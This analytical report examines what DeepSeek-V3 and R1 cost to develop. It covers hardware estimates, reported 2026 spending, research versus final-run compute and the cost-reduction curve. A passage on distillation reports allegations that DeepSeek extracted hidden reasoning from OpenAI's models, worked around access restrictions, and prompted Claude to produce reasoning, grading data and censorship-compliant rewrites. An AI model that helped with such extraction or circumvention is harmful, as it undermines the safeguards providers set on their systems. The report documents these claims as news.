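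Even commentators who disputed the cost claim respected the engineering. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations". He singled out a more compact way of storing attention data, which mainly lowers the cost of serving the model, and how far DeepSeek had pushed the mixture of experts. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had little reason to be generous. Patel and colleagues went further and credited DeepSeek with innovations that leading laboratories had not yet achieved. Lambert thought that only three to five other laboratories had done such optimizations well.

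The same commentators suspected that US companies already had some of the techniques. Amodei left the question open. He wrote that US laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's innovations "to the extent that" they had not already discovered them. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped publishing such details about their leading models. But at least one leading US company was not using these methods in its flagship model. Meta, which did publish such details, released its flagship model of July 2024 without a mixture of experts, FP8 training or multi-token prediction, even though its own researchers had proposed multi-token prediction.

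Nearly every component of V3 had a published precedent, but no published model of this size had combined them and still kept its chips busy. Doing so remains difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 21% of peak BF16 chip speed during steady pre-training. Beam's developers, like DeepSeek, count computation by the parameters activated for each token. V3 reached about 35% by nearly the same count. The comparison is rough because Beam's chips, Nvidia B300s, calculate more than twice as fast as V3's H800s and are probably harder to keep supplied with data.

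DeepSeek also explained its methods in unusual detail. Lambert considered the technical report more valuable than the model's parameters and said his team at Ai2, a US research institute, was taking direct inspiration from it.

### Whether scarcity drove the innovation

A popular explanation was that US export controls had forced DeepSeek to be inventive. When V3 appeared, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, in a post Simon Willison quotes in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, that if the model held up in further tests, it would be an impressive display of "research and engineering under resource constraints". His remark describes the conditions DeepSeek worked in, but not necessarily why it succeeded. Amodei rejected the causal claim, writing that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained by resources than US companies and that export controls were "not the main factor".

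Both accounts suit the people who give them. Amodei argues in his essay for stricter export controls, which would look worse if they had made a Chinese rival more efficient. Lambert observed that doing more with less is an attractive story for a Chinese company under export controls, and that he would probably tell it too.

The controls affected DeepSeek's hardware in two ways, and the V3 design sheds different light on each. One was the quality of the chips. On the H800, Nvidia cut the NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Zhao and colleagues describe one clear consequence. They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations across several chips and needs fast links between them, whereas Meta used it eight ways for Llama. (A SemiAnalysis article that Lambert quotes had judged the cut "not restrictive" for this very technique.)

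But slow links do not explain V3's main saving, its use of a mixture of experts. This design needs more communication than a dense model, so it is an odd choice for a company whose chief problem is slow links. The delays that DualPipe hides also come mostly from the network between servers, which the H800's restrictions did not affect. DeepSeek's network ran at 400 gigabits per second for each chip, the same speed as Meta's. Hopper chips generally, not just the versions for China, have limited precision when adding FP8 numbers. US companies could wait for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which supports finely scaled 8-bit numbers in hardware. Lambert expected a ban on selling Blackwell to China, and DeepSeek wrote its own software instead.

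The controls also limited the number of chips, and the case that scarcity drove DeepSeek's efficiency is stronger here. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network they designed could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would have taken about 627 days on 2,048 chips. Meta had enough chips to choose a simple and stable design that used eleven times as much computation as V3, which would have been impractical on DeepSeek's cluster.

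This does not show that scarcity produced the solution. Google researchers developed mixtures of experts without any shortage imposed by export controls, and every developer gains from cheaper training because it can spend the savings on a stronger model. At most, scarcity gave DeepSeek a stronger reason to accept the extra engineering and the risk of instability. Even that assumes DeepSeek could not have assembled a better cluster. With 10,000 chips working together, the Llama run would have taken about four months. Amodei's denial rests on reports, which he said he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips in all. If the reports were right, it is still unclear how many of those chips DeepSeek could have connected for a single run.

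## What the six-million-dollar figure leaves out

DeepSeek has published the cost of V3's final training run but not the cost of developing the model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on how much it discloses, found no disclosed total for the computing power used to develop its models, including experiments. Outsiders have estimated what DeepSeek spent on chips, and people who know its finances have since given figures to the press. Their figures range from tens of millions of dollars to more than two billion, mainly because they measure different things.

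### Experiments, data and salaries

The cost of the experiments that DeepSeek described can be roughly estimated. To test multi-token prediction, for example, it trained two 229-billion-parameter models on 540 billion tokens each. If those models used 8.9% of their parameters per token, as V2 did, each took about 2% as much computation as V3's pre-training, which would cost a little over $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The V3 report describes only a handful of experiments on that scale, so together they probably cost less than $1 million.

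DeepSeek must have run many more experiments that it did not describe. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the computing power of the reported run. That would add $11 million to $22 million, the price of 100 to 200 runs like the ones above. Lambert had no access to DeepSeek's records and was reasoning from common practice. Laboratories typically train thousands of small models, with one to seven billion parameters, so that they waste little time on large runs that fail. In post-training, his own team likewise fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it settled on a method for Tülu 3, and a final-run figure would include only one of them.

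DeepSeek reported no failed full-scale runs for V3, so such runs may have added nothing to the cost. But V3 depended on earlier projects. Patel and colleagues write that multi-head latent attention, the compact way of storing attention data that Amodei praised, took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek introduced it in V2, so the V3 figure excludes the cost of developing it.

The cost of data is unknown. DeepSeek told users that it combines public web text with data licensed from other companies, but Stanford CRFM found no list of the main sources and no information about payment. Human annotators also edited some of the example answers for R1.

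Salaries are easier to bound. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert thought staff could easily cost more than $10 million a year, or about $72,000 per author. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees and had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. If every employee had earned $1.3 million, the payroll would have been $195 million, which is certainly too high. Even Lambert's low figure is nearly twice the cost of V3's final run. By September 2026 the company had grown to about 300 people, according to *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), an article on its planned stock market listing.

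### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the hardware

The largest omission is the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek calculated the figure by applying an assumed rental price to the 2,048 chips it used to train V3 over 57 days. But a company that owns its chips has to pay for them even when no training run is using them, and DeepSeek had access to many more than 2,048.

Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. They put the cost of buying the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. heise online's *DeepSeek* lists the chips included in the $1.6 billion, among them 10,000 A100s from before the export controls.

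| Chip | Estimated number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Bought in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Made for China, later restricted |
| H100 | 10,000 | Gray market |
| H20 | 30,000 | Made for China, some still on order in January 2025 |
| Total | 60,000 | |

This comes to about $26,700 per chip, including its share of the server. Lambert used a market price of $30,000 for a single H100, and the A100 and H20 are weaker chips, so the total is reasonable if the chip counts are right.

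Those numbers are the weak point, since they come from a model of chip shipments that SemiAnalysis sells to clients and the public cannot check them. The H100 figure is the most disputed, because Nvidia and US officials later gave conflicting accounts of DeepSeek's chips. An early summary of the SemiAnalysis work also put server spending at $1.3 billion. Patel and colleagues were more confident of a lower bound, writing that DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history was "well higher than $500M".

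High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the fleet, which was spread across several places, and used it for trading, research, training and serving customers, not just for V3. If the estimate is right, the 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could supply 175 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 1.6% of that. So neither $1.6 billion nor $5.576 million is the real cost of V3.

### Whether the $944 million is a yearly cost

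Patel and colleagues don't say what period the $944 million covers. It is very unlikely to be an annual cost, though some retellings treat it as one. Sixty thousand chips running continuously provide 526 million GPU-hours a year, so $944 million a year would be $1.80 per GPU-hour for operation alone. Later in 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that owning and operating an H100 cost $1.42 per hour in total.

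The figure makes sense if it covers about four years, a plausible working life for a server:

Operation: $944 million ÷ (526 million GPU-hours × 4) ≈ $0.45 per GPU-hour

Purchase: $1,600 million ÷ (526 million GPU-hours × 4) ≈ $0.76 per GPU-hour

These add up to $1.21, a little below the H100 figure, which is about right for a fleet that includes older and weaker chips. On this reading, buying the servers and running them for their lifetime would cost $2.5 billion, or about $640 million a year.

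Lambert reached a similar figure by a rougher method. He thought a year of operating DeepSeek would cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, and that the same company in the US might cost more than $1 billion. Most of the cost was computing. He assumed the GPUs for a large cluster would cost over $1 billion and put electricity and similar items at more than $10 million a year. He acknowledged he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips, or what it costs to run a business in China.

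The $500 million and $640 million figures are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right. Lambert took his upper estimate of DeepSeek's chip count from SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel and recommended the firm's method for working out the cost of ownership. If SemiAnalysis overcounted the chips, Lambert's figure is probably too high as well.

### The spending reported in 2026

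Better evidence appeared in August 2026, when The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people familiar with the company's finances. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, also reports spending on AI infrastructure, which covers renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. DeepSeek had not replied to a request for comment.

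| | 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan ($167 million) | 11 billion yuan ($1.64 billion) |
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan ($7 million) | 475 million yuan ($71 million) |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan ($130 million) | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |
| Revenue plus net loss | about 980 million yuan ($136 million) | 1.19 billion yuan ($177 million) |

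(The dollar amounts assume 7.2 yuan to the dollar for 2025 and 6.72 for 2026, the rate implied by The Information's own conversion.)

The last row roughly measures the company's total costs, since a loss is the amount by which costs exceed income. In 2026 it is only about a ninth of the infrastructure spending. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against inferring the loss from the infrastructure figure. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it. If a company pays $100,000 upfront for a server and uses it for four years, its accounts show a cost of $25,000 each year. An outsider who counts the company's servers at the end of the second year and looks up their prices will still arrive at $100,000. DeepSeek probably spent most of the 11 billion yuan on equipment, or on rent paid in advance, that will count as a cost in later years.

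This is also why the reported spending can't directly confirm or refute SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion, which is the purchase price of hardware accumulated since 2021. DeepSeek could have had access to all of that hardware in January 2025 and still spent only $167 million that year. The 11 billion yuan figure also converts to about $1.6 billion, but this is a coincidence.

But the figures give some reason to doubt the estimate. Even if DeepSeek had spent none of the $167 million on renting servers, it could have bought only about 6,000 chips at the fleet's average price. H20s presumably cost less than the average, so it might have bought somewhat more. Either most of the 30,000 H20s had already arrived by January 2025, or High-Flyer paid for the rest, or many of the orders fell through.

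The total cost of about $136 million in 2025 is harder to reconcile with the estimates. It has to cover staff, electricity and the year's depreciation on any chips DeepSeek owns, yet it is about a quarter of Lambert's $500 million and a fifth of the $640 million implied by SemiAnalysis. High-Flyer could account for the difference if it owned most of the hardware and charged DeepSeek little for it. In that case, DeepSeek's accounts understate what its models cost to develop. Otherwise, both outside estimates were several times too high. Nobody has published what High-Flyer charged, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

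Even the lowest of these numbers is far above the headline figure. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending in 2025 was 30 times the cost of V3's final run.

By 2026, DeepSeek's infrastructure bill had risen from 100 million yuan a month to about 1.6 billion. In *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, 张 describes the net loss as narrowing, but that compares a seven-month loss with a twelve-month one. The monthly loss grew from 78 million yuan to 102 million, despite a healthy gross margin on sales. The summary above 黄's article has a more serious error. It dates the 11 billion yuan of spending to 2025, which would mean DeepSeek spent nine times as much in the year of R1's release as it reportedly did.

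### How much computing goes into final runs

Other laboratories also spend much more on research than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on inference. It based the $5 billion on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research cost was "amortized" over several years, so only part of it appeared in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the $1 billion. The documents dated from September, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts.

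Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Those runs cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the research and development total. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

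| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the companies' own documents, but the shares are estimates. Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of each released model to GPU-hours, assuming that chips ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training, and priced each GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes research on them. Z.ai's disclosed total covers computing services from other companies but not hardware it owned, so its true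 share may be lower than 12.3%.

If DeepSeek resembled these companies, research and development computing for V3 and R1 would have cost $26 million to $61 million, compared with $5.9 million for their final runs. Lambert's estimate of the experiments gives a lower total of $17 million to $28 million for V3 alone. These ranges are rough, since DeepSeek might have been more or less economical than the other companies. But they suggest that computing for the two models cost roughly three to ten times the headline figure, which is still well below the hundreds of millions it takes to build and staff a laboratory.

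A follower might be expected to be more economical, because a company at the frontier has to try many ideas that fail, while its rivals can read the papers, hear the rumors, or just learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their data and found that MiniMax fits it but Z.ai does not. They had only three companies and wide margins of error, so they drew no firm conclusion.

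### Final run against final run, company against company

The misleading comparison of January 2025 was between the cost of DeepSeek's final training run and US companies' total spending. For OpenAI, that would mean comparing $5.6 million with the $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024, a ratio of almost 900. Most of that ratio comes from comparing a final run with all research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million, 85 times as much as those of V3 and R1, and that total covers more models.

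Comparing individual models gives smaller and more varied ratios. The table uses DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour for all three models. The range for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

| Final training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | $62 million | 11 |
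| GPT-4.5 | 86–396 million | $173–792 million | 31–142 |

V3 looks especially cheap next to GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest investment in a model during the period. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that commentators most often compared with V3, is a fairer match. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 3 to 15 times V3's pre-training compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost tens of millions of dollars to train, is in a similar range. V3's final run was cheaper than those of its American rivals, but probably by a factor of about ten rather than hundreds.

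The gap between companies is wider. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, a hundred times DeepSeek's reported infrastructure spending. If DeepSeek kept up its early 2026 pace all year, it would spend $2.8 billion, and OpenAI's budget would be about 18 times as large. Both ratios are approximate because DeepSeek's figures include equipment that it will use for years and exclude any use of High-Flyer's chips, while OpenAI has mostly rented its equipment.

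DeepSeek's founder no longer presents thrift as enough. In *China's AI financing gap*, Stan (2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

### Inputs DeepSeek did not pay for

DeepSeek may also have benefited from work that other companies paid for. The main allegation is that it used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

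OpenAI first accused DeepSeek around the time of R1's release. It claimed that DeepSeek had tricked its models into revealing their reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI renewed the accusation in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, report that OpenAI alleged "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

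Anthropic gave more detail eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Still others asked it to rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to two other Chinese developers, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

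In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of industrial-scale distillation (China Economic Review, *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

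DeepSeek had already given a narrower answer in the supplement to its Nature paper on R1, which Stanford CRFM quotes. It stated that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The company wrote that in the final phase of pre-training, "we did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI". This explanation is plausible, because by 2024 such text was common on the web and hard to filter out. But it covers only pre-training, and OpenAI's complaint about hidden reasoning concerned the kind of data that developers use in post-training.

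Buying the outputs at list price would hardly have changed the total. R1's final set of example answers contained 4.3 billion tokens. If all of them had come from o1, at OpenAI's price of $60 per million output tokens, they would have cost $258,000, about 4% of the combined cost of V3 and R1. The 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic reported would have cost even less. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed for the other two companies, they would contain at most 3.75 billion tokens and cost under $100,000 at $25 per million, the output price that 张 gives for Claude Opus 5. If DeepSeek was collecting them for a later model, as Lambert assumed, they also came too late to affect V3 or R1. Only distillation in pre-training could raise the cost much. A trillion tokens at $10 per million would cost $10 million, but nobody has produced evidence that DeepSeek used outputs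 on that scale.

The price of the outputs does not measure how much they helped DeepSeek. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. It has a commercial interest in this claim and uses it to support the export controls it favors. Lambert, who builds open models, thought that 150,000 samples would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and were probably the work of a small team. He took the numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously because together they could amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the example answers for his own team's Olmo 3.

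In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that a small amount of distilled data can still matter when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, because a stronger model's answers can get the developer's own model started. After that, the developer has to generate and filter more data and carry out extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model learns mostly from its own attempts. He therefore expects distillation to matter less as developers devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning. By the same reasoning, distillation could have mattered more at the time of R1, when reinforcement learning accounted for less of a model's ability.

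DeepSeek also had engineering help from Nvidia. In a January 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described documents about this help that Nvidia had given to Congress. *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes Nvidia's explanation that the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem" and improve Nvidia's own products. The letter also asserts that Nvidia's support allowed DeepSeek to improve R1 dramatically. The committee was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales, but if its account is right, Nvidia paid for some of the engineering behind DeepSeek's efficiency.

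Knowledge of what worked was probably the most valuable thing DeepSeek got for free. Lambert expected many teams to reproduce o1-style models at a tenth of OpenAI's cost once they knew such models were possible. On that view, R1 would have been much cheaper to develop than o1 even if DeepSeek had never collected any answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek in turn published its methods and model parameters, which gave its competitors the same advantage.

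## Whether V3 was on the expected cost-reduction curve

The cost of training a model of a given ability falls every year, along what is called the cost-reduction curve, so V3 should have cost less than an equally good model from early 2024 even if DeepSeek had invented nothing. In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3 was an expected point on this curve, and that the only new thing was that the first company to reach it was Chinese. His argument holds for some plausible inputs and fails for others, mainly because Anthropic has never published the exact cost of the model he used for comparison. If costs were falling three- to fourfold a year, V3's cost was within a factor of about 2.4 of the prediction, above or below.

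### The argument in steps

Amodei first observes that more training gives steadily better results. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware lower the cost of reaching a given score, so after a twofold improvement, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

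He then compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. With costs falling fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He also judged V3 to be behind Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that half of Sonnet's training budget would have been enough to match V3. Multiplying the fourfold reduction by two, he concluded that a cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would be "totally normal".

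As a formula:

expected saving = (yearly factor)^(years elapsed) × capability discount

Amodei's figures: 4¹ × 2 = 8

The actual saving is Sonnet's cost divided by V3's. If it is larger than the expected saving, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted, and if it is smaller, V3 was more expensive.

An eightfold saving is the most his dates support. He counts the 9 to 12 months up to the date of his essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, and elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap between the two models at 7 to 10 months. For that gap, the same formula gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he put the age of the US models at six months to a year, which gives 4 to 8 times.

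Patel and colleagues made a similar case that week. They also used a rate of fourfold a year, and pointed out that GPT-4o, which V3 had beaten, dated from May 2024. They told readers not to be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of 2025. They credited Amodei with the view that progress could reach tenfold, but in his essay tenfold is the size of a rare single improvement, not a yearly rate.

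Amodei compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original GPT-4. Sonnet came out 15 months later, beat GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much, which is equivalent to a 6.3-fold fall in price per year. Prices also depend on each company's profit margin, so the comparison is weak evidence about training costs.

### The result under other assumptions

Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million, $30 million or $50 million, V3's actual saving was 3.6, 5.4 or 9.0-fold respectively. The table compares these figures with the expected saving over 7 to 10 months, keeping his discount of two.

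| Yearly factor | Expected saving | Sonnet cost $20 million (3.6) | Sonnet cost $30 million (5.4) | Sonnet cost $50 million (9.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.7–3.1 | beyond | beyond | beyond |
| 3 | 3.8–5.0 | just below | just beyond | beyond |
| 4 | 4.5–6.3 | below | on the curve | beyond |
| 10 | 7.7–13.6 | below | below | on the curve |

At Amodei's own rate of cost reduction, whether V3 was on the expected curve depends only on what Sonnet cost, which he presumably knew but his readers did not. He wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". With the eightfold saving he expected, this is true if Sonnet cost less than $45 million. With the shorter gap between the two models, it is true only if Sonnet cost less than about $25 million to $35 million.

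The capability discount matters just as much. Without it, if costs fall fourfold a year, the expected saving is only a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and V3 is beyond the curve at all three Sonnet prices.

### How fast training costs were falling

The oldest estimate comes from Amodei's team at OpenAI, where he worked in 2020. The team used evidence from image recognition to estimate an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) summarizes the result as a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier. Amodei thought progress had sped up since, and he added an allowance for hardware and for using it more efficiently.

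The standard estimate for language models comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

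Later researchers used benchmark scores and got higher numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k from families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. But this factor is very sensitive to k. It is four using only the Llama 2 family and twenty using only the Llama 3.1 family, and the full range is 1 to 50.

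Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, almost exactly the period relevant to V3. They separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress was 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart. On difficult mathematics problems it was 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year. Both annual rates are close to Amodei's guess.

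The same analysis gives no sign that DeepSeek was exceptionally efficient. Its models used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while Microsoft's used it 60 times as efficiently. DeepSeek's figure is an average over all its models, and efficiency varied enormously within companies. The figure also depends on how one counts the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters, instead of the 37 billion active ones, would overstate its training computation 18-fold.

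### Doubts about a single rate

Gundlach and colleagues question whether a yearly rate means much. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the computation. The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold for a modest level of performance to 29-fold for a more demanding one. When they extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's 22,000-fold total.

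On this account, most of the measured progress came from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale, so the rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to dense transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

Transformers were already standard when Anthropic trained Sonnet, so if the historical rate mostly reflects the move away from LSTMs, it is a poor guide to what developers could gain during 2024. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from a dense transformer to a mixture of experts would give only about a twofold saving in computation. V3's saving was at least 3.6-fold, so something else would have to explain the rest.

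However, their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while their conclusions concern models trained with 10²² or more. Epoch AI's 2024 study had considered whether the gains grow with scale and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may be the larger source of progress.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how quickly training became more efficient by training small models on every combination of seven public recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the necessary computation 12-fold over the period, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined rate was only 1.57-fold a year. They expect a higher rate for large models, because many improvements help only at scale, and they did not test mixtures of experts.

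Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. The essay uses V3 to show why such rates are puzzling. V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold a year would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Better data and the effects of scale could both help explain the discrepancy. The essay also points out a flaw in the 2024 study, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is a serious problem for V3, because the dispute is about whether one laboratory was ahead of the others.

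### Catching up is cheaper than leading

V3 reached a level that US companies had already reached, and followers may move along a steeper curve because they can learn from the leaders. To measure this, Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, tracked the least computation any developer had yet needed to reach each of several benchmark scores. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median and 57-fold a year in a weighted average.

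Scher presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Later models were more likely to be reasoning models, which need less training for a given score but more computation each time someone uses them. A commenter thought the method overestimated the rate but agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up.

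The next table shows what each estimate implies for V3. The last column gives the Sonnet cost at which V3 would be exactly on the curve, assuming a gap of 7 to 10 months, Amodei's twofold discount and equal compute prices. If Sonnet cost more than that, V3 was cheaper than the curve predicts.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Break-even cost of Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | $15–16 million |
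| OpenAI in 2020, image recognition | 1.7 | $15–17 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | $17–21 million |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 2.8 | $20–27 million |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | $23–32 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | $32–50 million |
| Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training | 10 | $43–76 million |
| Scher's median, catching up | 16 | $56–112 million |

The lower estimates put V3 ahead of the curve for almost any reading of "a few $10M's", while the highest put it behind. The middle estimates put it close to the curve if Sonnet cost about $30 million.

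Amodei's fourfold rate included better hardware, which is another reason to prefer the lower half of the table. DeepSeek's H800s were no newer than the chips available to Anthropic in early 2024, so the savings had to come from methods and data. The main reason to prefer the upper half is that DeepSeek was a follower. But saying that V3 was on the follower's curve is a weaker claim than Amodei's. It would mean that any competent latecomer could have made V3 cheaply, but not necessarily that a frontier company could have done so without others to learn from.

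### The discount and the two versions of Sonnet

Amodei called his twofold discount "quite generous" to V3 but did not explain how he arrived at it. He wrote that Sonnet remained "notably ahead" in many of Anthropic's own and outside evaluations, especially in real-world coding. He also conceded that a single number for a model's place on the scaling curve is a crude average.

Published test results were mixed. Data Phoenix's *The massive DeepSeek V3 rivals many of the latest openly available models* summarizes DeepSeek's own results, in which Sonnet beat V3 on only two coding benchmarks. Sonnet's lead on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, fits Amodei's remark. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that V3 scored 48.5% and Sonnet 45.3% on Polyglot, a test of difficult problems in several programming languages.

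Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first in June 2024 and an improved one in October. DeepSeek compared V3 with the October version. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a commentary published in the same week as Amodei's essay, objected that his praise for Sonnet's coding also applied to the later version, while his dates applied to the earlier one. Amodei doesn't specify in the essay which version he meant.

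The capability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated show how much this could matter. They gave the June version 1.81 and the October version 1.97. By their formula, the difference is worth this much training computation:

e^((1.97 − 1.81) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 2.6

With the values of k from the individual Llama families, the estimated improvement between the two Sonnets ranges from a factor of 2.2 to 3.8, which is at least as large as Amodei's entire discount. If V3 was a factor of two behind the October version, it was level with the June version or slightly ahead of it. If costs fall fourfold a year, the expected saving relative to the June version is then only a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4, and V3 cost less than the curve predicts even if Sonnet cost only $20 million.

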